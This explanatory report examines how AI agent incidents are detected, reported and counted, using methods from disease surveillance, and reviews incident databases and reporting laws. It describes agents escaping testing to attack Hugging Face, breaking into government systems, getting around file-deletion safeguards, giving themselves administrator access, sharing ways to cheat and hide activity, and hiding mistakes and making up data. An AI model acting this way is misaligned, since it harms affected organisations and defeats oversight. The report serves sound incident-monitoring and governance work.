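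Proverbio, Kemp and colleagues (2022), in *Performance of early warning signals for disease re-emergence*, tried to reduce such problems by selecting their records and smoothing out weekly cycles. They discarded countries where more than 5% of tests were positive near the transition, which suggests that too few people were being tested. They divided the remaining ten countries or regions by how well each fitted the theory's assumptions.

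In the six places that fitted better, the variance had an AUC of 0.67 or 0.71, depending on how the researchers removed the long-term trend. In the other four, the AUC was 0.20 or 0.09, so the variance tended to fall. The reproduction number rose faster in most of these four places, and their counts often had more irregular noise, which Proverbio and colleagues suggest could come from social behaviour or imperfect reporting. Because the two problems tended to occur together, the comparison cannot show which one made the warning fail.

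Luxembourg came closest to having a complete count of infections. It ran more than 70,000 tests a week in a population of about 600,000, including tests of randomly selected people. Even with this much testing, when the disease rapidly re-emerged, the variance rose only about five days before the reproduction number passed 1. This was the longest warning in the study.

Most records have no such testing programme to support them, so very different histories can produce the same indicator value. In the earlier weekly example, the lag-1 autocorrelation is 0.33 when R0 is 0.5 and every case is reported. It is still 0.33 if R0 rises to 0.9 while reporting falls to about 6%. An analyst who sees no change in the autocorrelation before an outbreak might wrongly conclude that slowing down never occurred when falling reporting hid it, or blame falling reporting when transmission rose too quickly for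 slowing down to develop.

A successful warning can be just as ambiguous, because variance can rise for other reasons. More testing can raise it, and Looker and colleagues showed in 2026 that it can also rise when no loss of stability is approaching. Tredennick and colleagues suggest recording forecasts in advance and checking them as new data arrive. This would show how often the warnings are right, but explaining a failed warning would still require an estimate of the true number of infections that is independent of the case reports.

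## Who reports incidents involving AI agents, and what goes unreported

American doctors and laboratories have reported measles to health agencies for decades, but reporting of incidents involving AI agents is much newer and patchier. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, such as writing software or buying things online. An incident is an event in which an agent causes harm or takes a serious unauthorised action. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions an agent with remote access to a user's computer whose changes left the machine unusable. Journalists, AI companies, their customers and a few regulators each hear of some incidents, but nobody receives reports of all of them.

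### Public databases

Two of the largest public records of AI incidents are the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. *A simple classification of AI incident trajectories* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the AIID and 9,218 in the OECD monitor, which also listed 5,312 hazards, meaning events that could plausibly have led to an incident.

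The AI Incident Database (AIID) relies on people to submit material, mostly news articles, which human editors then check. Of its 5,866 submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, or about 40 each. Most contributors send in articles they happen to read, so the database could grow more slowly just because a few busy contributors lost interest.

The OECD monitor takes groups of related news articles from a commercial news service and uses language models to sort them into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. It processes four days of news at a time, so it may count an article published a week after the first reports as a second incident. The OECD counts an event as an incident only if harm occurred, while the AIID also accepts alleged harm and near harm.

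Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, merged these two databases with a third, the AIAAIC Repository, and found 9,001 separate incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. For 1,901 of them, they could compare what the companies involved told the US securities regulator before and after the incident. The companies reported fewer than 2% of these incidents. Because all 1,901 were already public, the comparison can't be used to estimate how many incidents only the companies know about.

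### What developers and cloud providers can see

Developers have much better information about incidents than public databases do. Ezell and colleagues list what an investigator would need, including logs of the agent's actions, details of the tools it used, and its chain of thought (the text a model writes while working out what to do). Public databases usually lack these records because nobody has to hand them over and they may contain private information. Without them, an outsider can often tell that an agent sent confidential files to a stranger, but not whether hidden instructions on a web page caused it to.

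*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) describes how developers look for problems. Fast automated filters check a model's inputs and outputs, slower programs examine suspicious cases, and others periodically search the stored logs. Developers then largely decide what to publish. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) covers one such review, for which OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, paused the training of its latest models.

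Even a developer sees only part of what happens. When a customer runs an agent on its own computers, the developer may see the text that passes through the model but not the damage to the customer's files. If the customer downloads an open model and runs it privately, the model's developer may see nothing.

Cloud providers, which rent out the computers that many agents run on, also see only part of what agents do. A provider that only rents out machines can usually see which account is using them, how much traffic they send and whether other companies complain of attacks from the machines' addresses, but not why an agent acted as it did. A provider that also hosts the model handles the agent's instructions and answers, although contracts and privacy rules may limit what it can store or read. Sidhu and colleagues conclude that no single company can see every sign of harm, because the signs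 are spread across cloud providers, developers, partner companies and app makers.

They also cite a study of incidents in cloud services for generative AI, in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. This suggests that automated monitoring misses a good deal even when a company watches its own systems. But the incidents were problems in running the services, so the figure does not measure how much agent misbehaviour cloud providers miss.

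The AI laws described below place reporting duties on those who develop, provide or deploy AI systems. A cloud company has these duties if it does one of these things, as Google does with its Gemini models, but not merely because someone else's agent runs on its machines. The EU's NIS2 directive, a cybersecurity law, also requires cloud providers to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning of a significant security incident. But if an agent uses a rented server to break into another company's systems, the provider's own service may keep working normally, and it is less clear that the provider would have to report anything. It might just close the customer's account, which would leave no public record.

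### Where incidents drop out

Mengesha and colleagues compare an incident's route into a public database to a funnel with a series of filters, including detection, attribution, disclosure and capture. An attack in July 2026 illustrates the first three.

According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. The attack came from OpenAI models that had escaped from internal testing, but Hugging Face announced it first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes using AI to analyse its logs in hours instead of days. Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker and blocked the work, so it switched to an open model. A victim with poorer logs or less expertise might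 have found much less.

Attribution means recognising that an AI system caused the harm. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts how OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 20 about Hugging Face credentials it had found during its own investigation. OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident only when Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked the credentials. Without that exchange, the attack might have remained attributed to an unknown hacker for much longer.

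Disclosure means that someone who knows about the incident tells others. OpenAI revealed its models' role within days but withheld many details. On July 24, Fortune (2026) reported that executives at other AI companies were demanding more information, and that OpenAI had promised a technical report after its review but had given no date.

Capture means that a database picks up the report. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes coding agents that got around safeguards against deleting files and destroyed important ones. Users had posted evidence of such behaviour on the social network X. A database that relies on news will miss a case like this if no journalist writes about it and no contributor submits it.

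Mengesha and colleagues list two more filters. Someone has to make a record that survives, and the incident has to fit the database's definition.

The next table shows how losses at the four main filters multiply. The percentages are invented, and each applies only to incidents that passed the earlier filters.

| Hypothetical case | Detected | Attributed to AI | Disclosed | Captured | Recorded out of 1,000 |
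|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical agent incident | 80% | 70% | 50% | 70% | 196 |
| The same, with each rate ten points higher | 90% | 80% | 60% | 80% | 346 |
| Shocking failure of a consumer product | 95% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 693 |
| Quiet failure inside a company | 50% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 20 |

In the first row, each filter passes at least half of the incidents that reach it, but only about a fifth of all incidents reach the database. If recording and definition each removed a tenth of the remaining incidents, 159 would be left. In the second row, slightly better reporting at every stage raises the count by 76%, even though the agents cause the same number of incidents. The last two rows start with equal numbers of incidents, but shocking failures would outnumber quiet ones in the database by about 35 to one.

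According to Mengesha and colleagues, incident databases are most likely to include sudden, dramatic and new kinds of harm that clearly involve AI, especially when a consumer product harms an English speaker who has the means to complain. They are least likely to include slow or widely spread harm, harm to poor or remote communities, and cases where the people involved have reasons to keep quiet.

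Suppose an AI purchasing agent at a Vietnamese furniture maker overpays suppliers by 2% for a year. Perhaps nobody notices, or an accountant does but blames a colleague who approved the payments. Even if she traces the error to the agent, the company gains nothing by telling the public, and few journalists would want the story. By contrast, a chatbot that insults an American teenager could be in both databases within a week.

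Companies' risk disclosures have a similar slant. Allmendinger and colleagues found that securities filings mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of incidents in which a system broke down, made errors or was attacked, but for only 2% of incidents that harmed society, such as by damaging democratic processes or public information. Companies write these filings for investors, so they have little reason to describe harm that doesn't cost them money.

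### Searching social media instead of the news

Shaffer Shane and colleagues tried to find incidents that never reach the news. They searched X for posts about "scheming", by which they mean an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its developers or users did not intend. They also included related behaviour, such as openly ignoring an instruction. Each post had to contain a screenshot or a link to a shared conversation as evidence of what the AI system had done. The researchers screened the posts, scored the evidence out of nine, kept cases that scored at least five and removed duplicates.

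Shaffer Shane and colleagues identified 698 incidents from more than 183,420 transcripts posted between October 2025 and March 2026. Many were technical failures that physically hurt nobody, which a newspaper would probably ignore. The researchers think their method could flag an incident within minutes, whereas reports can take days, weeks or months to enter existing news-based databases.

Social media has biases of its own. The researchers chose X partly because many of its users work with AI or are interested in AI safety. These users are more likely than others to recognise strange behaviour and think it worth posting. Someone who uses an agent at a bank or a hospital may notice the same behaviour but have to keep it confidential. Keyword searches may also miss posts that describe an incident, such as a deleted folder, in unexpected words or another language.

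A more basic problem is that scheming is covert, and users can post only about behaviour they notice. The collection therefore contains mainly failed or careless attempts at concealment. If agents became better at hiding what they do, the number of posts could fall while the problem grew. Screenshots can also be fake or omit the instructions that provoked the behaviour. Shared conversation links are harder to forge, but they usually come from chatbots, and screenshots are often the only evidence of what an agent did elsewhere.

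Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold between the first month and the last, while posts discussing scheming rose 1.7-fold, so growing interest in the subject probably does not explain the whole increase. But neither figure is adjusted for growth in the number of people using agents or in the amount of work each agent did.

### What the law requires

Some developers already have to report certain incidents, whether or not the public hears of them. The table covers the main duties in the European Union, California and New York.

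| Law | Who must report | How fast | Who receives the report | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, organisations that use them | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for other cases | National authorities | December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Without undue delay | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | August 2025 |
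| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | State authorities | January 2027 |

In July 2026, an amendment postponed the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Article 73 applies only to these systems, so companies should not have to report under it before those dates. The high-risk category covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and would usually exclude an ordinary coding agent. Article 55 is more relevant to agents because it covers the powerful models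 that many of them run on.

The EU law defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Sidhu and colleagues point out that this definition leaves out near misses.

SB 53 covers four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two involve death or bodily injury, caused either by unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or by a loss of control over the model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The fourth, which requires no actual harm, occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed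 to provoke deception, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that California judged the Hugging Face attack to be below the reporting threshold in SB 53. The agents had escaped their developer's control and broken into another company, but under the law a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. By August, OpenAI itself was asking California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

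New York's law, as amended in 2026, uses California's definition, so it probably wouldn't have covered the attack either. Its deadline is shorter than California's. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December 2025, her office said developers would have 72 hours to report after determining that an incident had occurred. Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific reports, but AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has since enacted incident reporting for frontier AI.

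High thresholds keep reporting manageable but are poorly suited to early warning. An epidemiologist looking for critical slowing down needs data on the small clusters of cases that precede a large outbreak. The equivalent for AI agents might be hundreds of minor unauthorised actions, almost none of which these laws cover.

The public will see little of what developers do report. Mengesha and colleagues note that reports in the EU go to different authorities, and that nobody has to combine or publish them. New York does not require publication either. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), California exempts the reports from its public records law but allows the state to share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies.

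From 2027, California will publish anonymised totals once a year, according to McGuireWoods (2025), another law firm. Yearly totals are much coarser than even monthly case counts. If the law still covers only very serious events at a handful of companies, many of the totals could be zero.

The reports may also contain too little to explain an incident. Davis Wright Tremaine lists their contents as the date, the nature of the incident and whether it involved the use of a frontier model. Ezell and colleagues describe a draft EU code of practice that also called for developers to report the chain of events and analyze the root cause, but did not explain how to do that analysis.

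Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents confidentially, through a portal linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. SB 53 protects whistleblowers at frontier developers, so incidents that a company has decided not to report could still come to light.

### Should reporting be voluntary or mandatory?

The main argument for voluntary, confidential reporting is that people are more candid when a report cannot be used to punish them. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) attributes companies' limited contributions to the AI Incident Database (AIID), which he founded, to the risk of legal liability. Victims must establish harm to sue for damages, and a company's own account of what went wrong could become evidence in court. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, with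 roughly 2,000 similar cases pending. McGregor notes that many companies instead collect complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without describing anything as harm.

OpenAI's experience could make other developers more cautious about disclosing incidents. *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general sued the company in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, blaming a lack of safeguards. Hugging Face had already made the attack public, so the lawsuit can't be clearly attributed to OpenAI's own disclosure. But a developer that finds a similar incident with no outside witness now has more reason to think that disclosing it might lead to a lawsuit.

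Confidentiality can encourage people to report their own mistakes, as it has in aviation. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers describe errors and near misses, and NASA removes their names. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. These reports are valuable because near misses are much more common than crashes. Sidhu and colleagues find no widely used equivalent for AI.

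The NASA system works partly because pilots know the regulator might learn of a violation some other way, which gives them a reason to seek the waiver. An AI developer may have the only evidence of an incident. Confidentiality would make reporting it less risky, but staying silent could still be safer for the developer.

Voluntary reporting also misses many incidents. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies of systems that rely mainly on doctors to volunteer reports. In the median study, 94% of side effects went unreported. Mandatory systems can capture far more. Mengesha and colleagues found 975 compulsory US crash reports for automated vehicles in 2025, but only four matching incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID).

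Even a legal duty to report does not guarantee complete records. American states require doctors to report measles, but agencies still miss an estimated 55% of cases. People can only report what they notice, and a duty could even discourage AI developers from looking, because SB 53's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident. A company that searches its logs less often will have fewer incidents to report. Regulators could reduce this incentive by also requiring developers to monitor their agents and keep the logs.

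Sidhu and colleagues cite proposals to make companies report every incident and near miss, which could reveal harms that look minor individually but add up. They also warn that authorities might struggle to review so many reports. Agents can carry out huge numbers of tasks, so even a very low rate of minor incidents could produce more reports than officials could read.

SB 53 requires companies to report incidents to an emergency office but keeps the reports confidential. Confidentiality may make companies more candid with the state, but it removes the pressure they would face if investors and customers could react to the reports. Allmendinger and colleagues cite evidence that American mines had fewer injuries after the law required their operators to include safety records in reports to investors.

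One compromise would be to require reports of serious harm and invite confidential reports of near misses, much as aviation does. McGregor suggests that governments start with security incidents, because they already have systems for sharing information about software vulnerabilities and companies are less likely to object. In June 2026, members of the US Congress introduced a bill, H.R. 9333, that he describes as a voluntary starting point. It would define terms such as "hazard", "failure" and "safety incident" and create a path to federal reporting. Even if reporting stayed voluntary, common definitions could help two companies with the same agent problem count it the same way.

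## Reading AI incident counts as surveillance data

The number of AI incidents in a database depends on how much people use AI, how often each use causes harm, and how much of that harm people record. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) treat incident counts much as health agencies treat case reports, as a noisy series that needs correcting before interpretation. They tried this on self-driving car incidents because California keeps a second, much fuller record of them.

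### Two records of the same cars

The AI Incident Database records 75 incidents involving self-driving cars over the 128 months from July 2014 to February 2025. It has none in 57% of those months and never more than four in one month. California requires every company that tests self-driving cars on public roads to report its mileage once a year and each collision within ten days, and it penalises companies that don't. The collision reports show as many as 22 collisions in a month.

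From January 2019 to February 2025, the monthly numbers in the two records had a correlation of only 0.12. Shifting one series by two months, to allow for slow news coverage, raised this to 0.20, which could still be chance. (The paper counts 85 months in this period, but the dates span only 74, so the exact figures may be slightly off.)

Small numbers explain part of the gap. California recorded about ten collisions a month. If monthly collisions had a standard deviation of five and each collision had the same 8% chance of entering the news-based database, the correlation would be only about 0.4 even with this steady underreporting, because chance would decide which few collisions got in. The real correlation is even lower, probably because journalists prefer dramatic crashes and the database also covers other places.

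Abraham and colleagues then used each record separately to sort every month into one of six phases, ranging from no known incidents, through rapid expansion, to rare incidents under control. The phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. An algorithm that detects abrupt changes in level found three in the database and five in the state's reports, and only two of the dates matched.

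The records even moved in opposite directions after October 2023, when Cruise suspended its robotaxis after one dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's collisions in the state's reports fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. The average in the news-based series was higher in the next six months than in the six months before, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to a surge in coverage. The increase was not statistically significant, but someone with only the news reports would not have learned that collisions had fallen.

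### Correcting for delay, use and attention

The average report appeared 170 days after the incident. A minority of very late reports accounts for much of that delay, since the curve that Abraham and colleagues fitted implies that half appear within about 17 days. Each incident has seven or eight reports on average, so many of the late ones are probably follow-up articles. To correct for the delay, the team used nowcasting to scale up the counts for the last six months. This method cannot correct a count of zero, which was the count in more than half of the months.

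Correcting for exposure means dividing incidents by the amount of use. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the database recorded 39 incidents and self-driving cars drove 23.4 million miles in California, which gives a rate of 1.67 incidents per million miles. The monthly number of incidents stayed flat, while the rate fell by an average of 0.023 a month. Abraham and colleagues suggest that the incidents result from growth in driving rather than rising danger. The evidence for this is weak, because the decline in the rate is not statistically significant (p = 0.27) and some of the incidents happened outside California.

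The team did not correct the car series for public attention, because they judged that bursts of coverage were too short to bias it. The Cruise suspension suggests that this was optimistic. They made the correction only in a second case study, of 296 incidents involving deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio), using the number of Google searches for "deepfake" as a measure of attention. In their model, the expected number of incidents was 88% higher when searches were one standard deviation higher, though this too could be chance (p = 0.12). Even with more data, adjusting for searches could remove some of the increase that the analyst wants to find, because a real wave of deepfake fraud would also make people search for the word.

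Nobody records how often people make deepfakes, so Abraham and colleagues measured exposure by the popularity of eight deepfake programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. From February to September 2025, the database gained 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the most in any period they identified. But their adjusted measure of risk was close to its long-term average, because the programs had become much more popular. They leave open whether the risk had returned to normal or the measure of exposure had grown faster than the harm.

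### Why the models were not enough

The phase model also worked poorly with such small counts. The average month had about 0.6 car incidents, so a single incident put a month almost half a standard deviation above average. No month could therefore fall into either of the phases for rare incidents. Moving one cut-off to half a standard deviation switched 26 months, a fifth of the record, from "unmitigated" to "mitigated", the label for harm that somebody has brought under control.

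Abraham and colleagues concluded that models like theirs are inadequate by themselves and that experts should decide the phase, using the models as one source of evidence. To show how, they read the incident reports themselves, and learned more from knowing which companies had cars on the road than they had from the statistics. They set aside Tesla's cars, which had human supervision, and identified three turning points in California: Waymo's first incident in 2016, the arrival of Cruise's robotaxis in 2022 and Cruise's exit after the accident in 2023.

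This is a sensible way to read a sparse record, but it was not a fair test of expert judgement, because the team already knew the outcome and had analysed the state's collision reports. A better test would give the news reports to several panels of experts who had not seen the official figures and compare their answers.

### When a steady bias cancels out

An analyst who only wants to know whether harm is rising may not need to know how much of it goes unrecorded. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that trends are more trustworthy than totals, because a stable bias cancels out when comparing periods. If a database records 1% of incidents in both years, a rise from 10,000 to 15,000 incidents appears as a rise from 100 to 150 reports, which is the same 50% increase. For the same reason, constant underreporting doesn't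 distort the trend in the mean of a disease's case counts.

The argument depends on the recorded share staying constant, and Mengesha and colleagues say it assumes a fixed way of measuring. In the example, reports would triple from 100 to 300 if the share doubled to 2% in the second year, but would fall to 75 if it halved to 0.5%, even though harm had grown.

Their own case study shows how misleading a count can be when the kind of report changes. They estimated how many conversations a year between Americans and chatbots about suicide or self-harm ended with the chatbot encouraging the user or failing to discourage them. The estimate rose by a factor of about 1.7, from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. The total number of conversations about suicide or self-harm tripled from 4 million to 12 million, so the share that ended this way fell from about 60% to a third.

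In the AI Incident Database, by contrast, a language model that read the entries counted two cases of harm in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nearly all the increase came from two entries that described general patterns instead of individual events. One was based on OpenAI's own figures for users who showed signs of suicidal thoughts. The number of matching entries in the OECD's monitor rose from eight to 77, but after the researchers removed duplicates and entries about general patterns, one case remained in 2024 and three in 2025.

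The estimates of 2.4 and 4 million avoid this problem because they don't rely on incident reports, but they depend heavily on figures from OpenAI, which the researchers applied to every company's chatbots. Mengesha and colleagues allowed for errors of up to a factor of two in the estimates of harm and 1.5 in those of exposure. Use was growing while harm per use was falling in 59% of their simulations, and the direction was too uncertain to classify in another 32%. A tenfold change in how much harm is detected would be far larger than either of those error margins.

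### OpenAI searches its logs

AI developers made such a change in the second half of 2026. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The company had seen warning signs weeks before the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Staff investigating the attack came across other incidents, and by September teams were searching the company's logs for more, Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz (2026) reported for Reuters in *Exclusive-OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*. OpenAI expected the review to take months. It covered roughly 50 petabytes of data, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* (2026).

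On September 16, OpenAI also published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out how the company will track, investigate and disclose cases of models behaving in unintended ways. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company was also introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues.

Three later reports gave more figures: *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* (Mills, 2026), *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (Slashdot, 2026, quoting Reuters) and *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). The figures count different things, as the table shows.

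| Date in 2026 | Figure | What it counts | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 21 | 1 | The attack on Hugging Face | Confirmed by OpenAI | OpenAI |
| September 16 | 6 | Reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour in the previous six months | Confirmed by OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Mid-September | About 24 | Incidents found inside the company | One unnamed person's estimate | Seetharaman and colleagues |
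| September 25 | More than 15 | Incidents made public since July | Disclosed by OpenAI, outside researchers or Australia's prime minister | Seetharaman and colleagues |
| September 25 | 53 | Postings of ChatGPT users' images on other websites | Confirmed by OpenAI | Mills |
| October 1 | More than 100 | Organisations that OpenAI had informed | Confirmed by OpenAI, but not a count of incidents | Slashdot |
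| October 16 | 4 | Further incidents, two of them "critical" | Confirmed by OpenAI | Forlini |

These numbers are unsuitable for plotting as a trend because the number of agents involved in an incident may differ from the number of organisations affected. OpenAI treated the 53 image postings as a single item on its incident page. The AI Incident Database likewise lists the Hugging Face attack, which involved a swarm of agents, as one incident with 12 reports.

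The estimate of two dozen also includes cases that OpenAI had not confirmed publicly. According to Mills, the company notifies affected organisations as it verifies cases that meet its criteria for disclosure, so other cases could still be under review or fail to meet them. Outsiders' findings can also be provisional. The research group Transluce reported that agents that appeared to come from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a US Department of Education website. OpenAI confirmed that its models had taken information from two other US agencies' websites, but said it had found no evidence of unauthorised access there.

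### How an old log raises a new count

Suppose a developer's agents cause ten incidents every month for a year, and its monitors catch 5% of them at the time. In the twelfth month, the developer searches its old logs and finds half of the incidents it had missed. It now knows of 63 incidents instead of six, although its agents behaved no worse.

The shape of the increase depends on which date the developer uses and how long it keeps its logs. The table gives the average monthly count in each case.

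| Method of counting | Months 1–6 | Months 7–11 | Month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By date of discovery | 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.5 |
| By date of incident, all logs kept | 5.25 | 5.25 | 5.25 |
| By date of incident, logs kept for six months | 0.5 | 5.25 | 5.25 |

Counting incidents by the date of discovery produces a large spike, which can be removed by using the date each incident occurred, but only if the old logs still exist. If the developer has deleted the logs from the first six months, incidents seem to increase tenfold in the seventh. This is one reason Ezell and colleagues' recommendations on which records developers should keep matter for counting incidents as well as for explaining them.

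A real incident can have several dates. Seetharaman and colleagues describe how OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government health data portal in June. The company discovered this in August and told the government on September 10, in an email to a general inbox. The public heard about it on September 23, when the prime minister mentioned it at the United Nations. The incident could be counted in June, August or September in a monthly series, and it would probably appear under September in a database built from news reports.

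The real number of incidents could have risen in 2026 too, because OpenAI was testing more powerful models and may have run more agents. To find out, the company could draw a random sample of agent runs from each month, search every sample in the same way and divide the incidents found by the number of runs sampled. If one run in 1,000 contained an incident, a sample of 10,000 runs would contain about ten, give or take three. That would be enough to detect a fourfold increase, but not a 20% increase.

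Comparing developers would not solve the problem, because they searched at about the same time. Anthropic, Google and Meta told Reuters or the public that they had found similar behaviour after the Hugging Face attack prompted them to look. A chart of the industry's incidents by discovery date would show a sharp rise in the second half of 2026 even if the behaviour of every company's agents had not changed for a year.

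### An illustration with epidemic numbers

If AI incidents did spread like infections, the epidemic formulas could show how little such data might reveal about slowing down. The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates for real agents. Suppose that each incident causes an average of 0.9 others, a generation lasts a week, and reports include 1% of incidents.

The formula for case reports gives a lag-1 autocorrelation of about 0.075 for the weekly counts. An estimate from 52 weekly counts has a standard error of about 0.14, almost twice the autocorrelation itself. Reducing the standard error to half the autocorrelation would take nearly 14 years of weekly data. An analyst who assumed complete reporting would infer an R0 of only about 0.16 from an autocorrelation of 0.075.

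Suppose that a search of the logs permanently raises reporting from 1% to 10%. R0 stays at 0.9, but the autocorrelation rises from 0.075 to 0.44, which could be mistaken for a rapid approach to the threshold.

In theory, the normalised second factorial moment avoids this problem, but O'Dea and Drake had to average 1,000 simulated series to make it useful. AI has far fewer than 1,000 independent developers. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents by Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. Even with ten independent series, the scatter would be about 1.6 times as large as the change O'Dea and Drake were trying to detect.

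A large cloud provider might get around this by treating each customer as a separate series. Suppose each customer had one new chain of incidents a week and the same R0 of 0.9. At 1% reporting, a customer would produce about five reports a year and would have two in the same week only about once every two years. The factorial moment depends only on weeks with at least two reports, so most customers' estimates for any one year would be zero. Pooling the customers would help, but many use the same few models, and a faulty update could cause incidents for thousands of them at once.

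### Where the comparison with disease fails

Most AI incidents don't cause one another. If one coding agent deletes a bank's files and another deletes a school's, a flaw in the model they share may explain both, but the first incident did not lead to the second. Such incidents have no reproduction number to estimate and no epidemic threshold to approach. Their counts could still look like those of a system slowing down near a threshold. If a flawed update stayed in use for three months, incidents would stay high for three months, and neighbouring weekly counts would resemble each other.

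A few incidents have something like a chain of transmission. Axios describes an OpenAI model that found signing keys left behind by earlier agents and used them to give itself administrator access. Agents also took over a mostly defunct German wiki and shared ways to cheat on tasks and get around restrictions, so other agents could have learned to misbehave from them. These examples show that incidents can spread, but they don't show how many others an average incident causes, which the epidemic formulas require.

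The definition of an AI incident is also less stable than that of a measles case, which a laboratory can confirm by testing for the same virus every year. The OpenAI incidents that Seetharaman and colleagues describe range from spam-like messages on websites to the attack on Hugging Face, and deciding whether to count a spam message takes judgement. Under its September framework, OpenAI intends to favour disclosure "even when significance is uncertain", so it will probably report more minor cases than before. Developers also replace their models every few months, so a two-year series may cover several quite different systems.

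People and agents may also conceal incidents. Two people familiar with OpenAI's review told Reuters that the review was locked down and shaped by the company's lawyers. Reuters had earlier reported, and OpenAI denies, that lawyers discouraged investigators from looking beyond the Hugging Face attack. MacDonald (2026) notes in *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* that Reuters, not OpenAI, made the takeover of the German wiki public.

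Concealment by agents would be harder to correct for. The six cases that OpenAI published in September included models that hid mistakes and made up data (Constantin, 2026, *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*). Agents on the wiki also exchanged ways to hide what they were doing. Patients sometimes hide an illness, but counting measles cases does not make the virus harder to detect in laboratory tests. If agents became better at avoiding notice, recorded incidents could fall while the problem grew, as could posts on X about scheming.

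These differences are good reasons not to look for critical slowing down in today's AI incident data. The rest of what epidemiologists know about surveillance is much harder to dismiss on these grounds, because reporting bias, delays and exposure affect a count whether or not the events in it spread. All three affected the counts of self-driving car crashes that Abraham and colleagues studied, even though crashes are not contagious.

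Increased exposure alone could account for a large rise in incidents involving agents. Trout and colleagues report that businesses' spending on the most advanced AI grew by more than 300% in 2025, so it more than quadrupled. If incidents per dollar stayed the same, a fourfold increase in spending would turn 20 incidents in one year into 80 in the next. If developers also found twice the share of them, the count would reach 160.

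Spending is an imperfect measure of use because prices change, and the number of tasks is imperfect because tasks vary in length. Trout and colleagues say that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, which is an eightfold increase in a year. An agent that works for eight hours has more chances to do damage than one that works for an hour. Incidents per task could therefore rise while incidents per hour of work fell, and a regulator would need both figures to tell whether agents were becoming more dangerous or just doing longer tasks.
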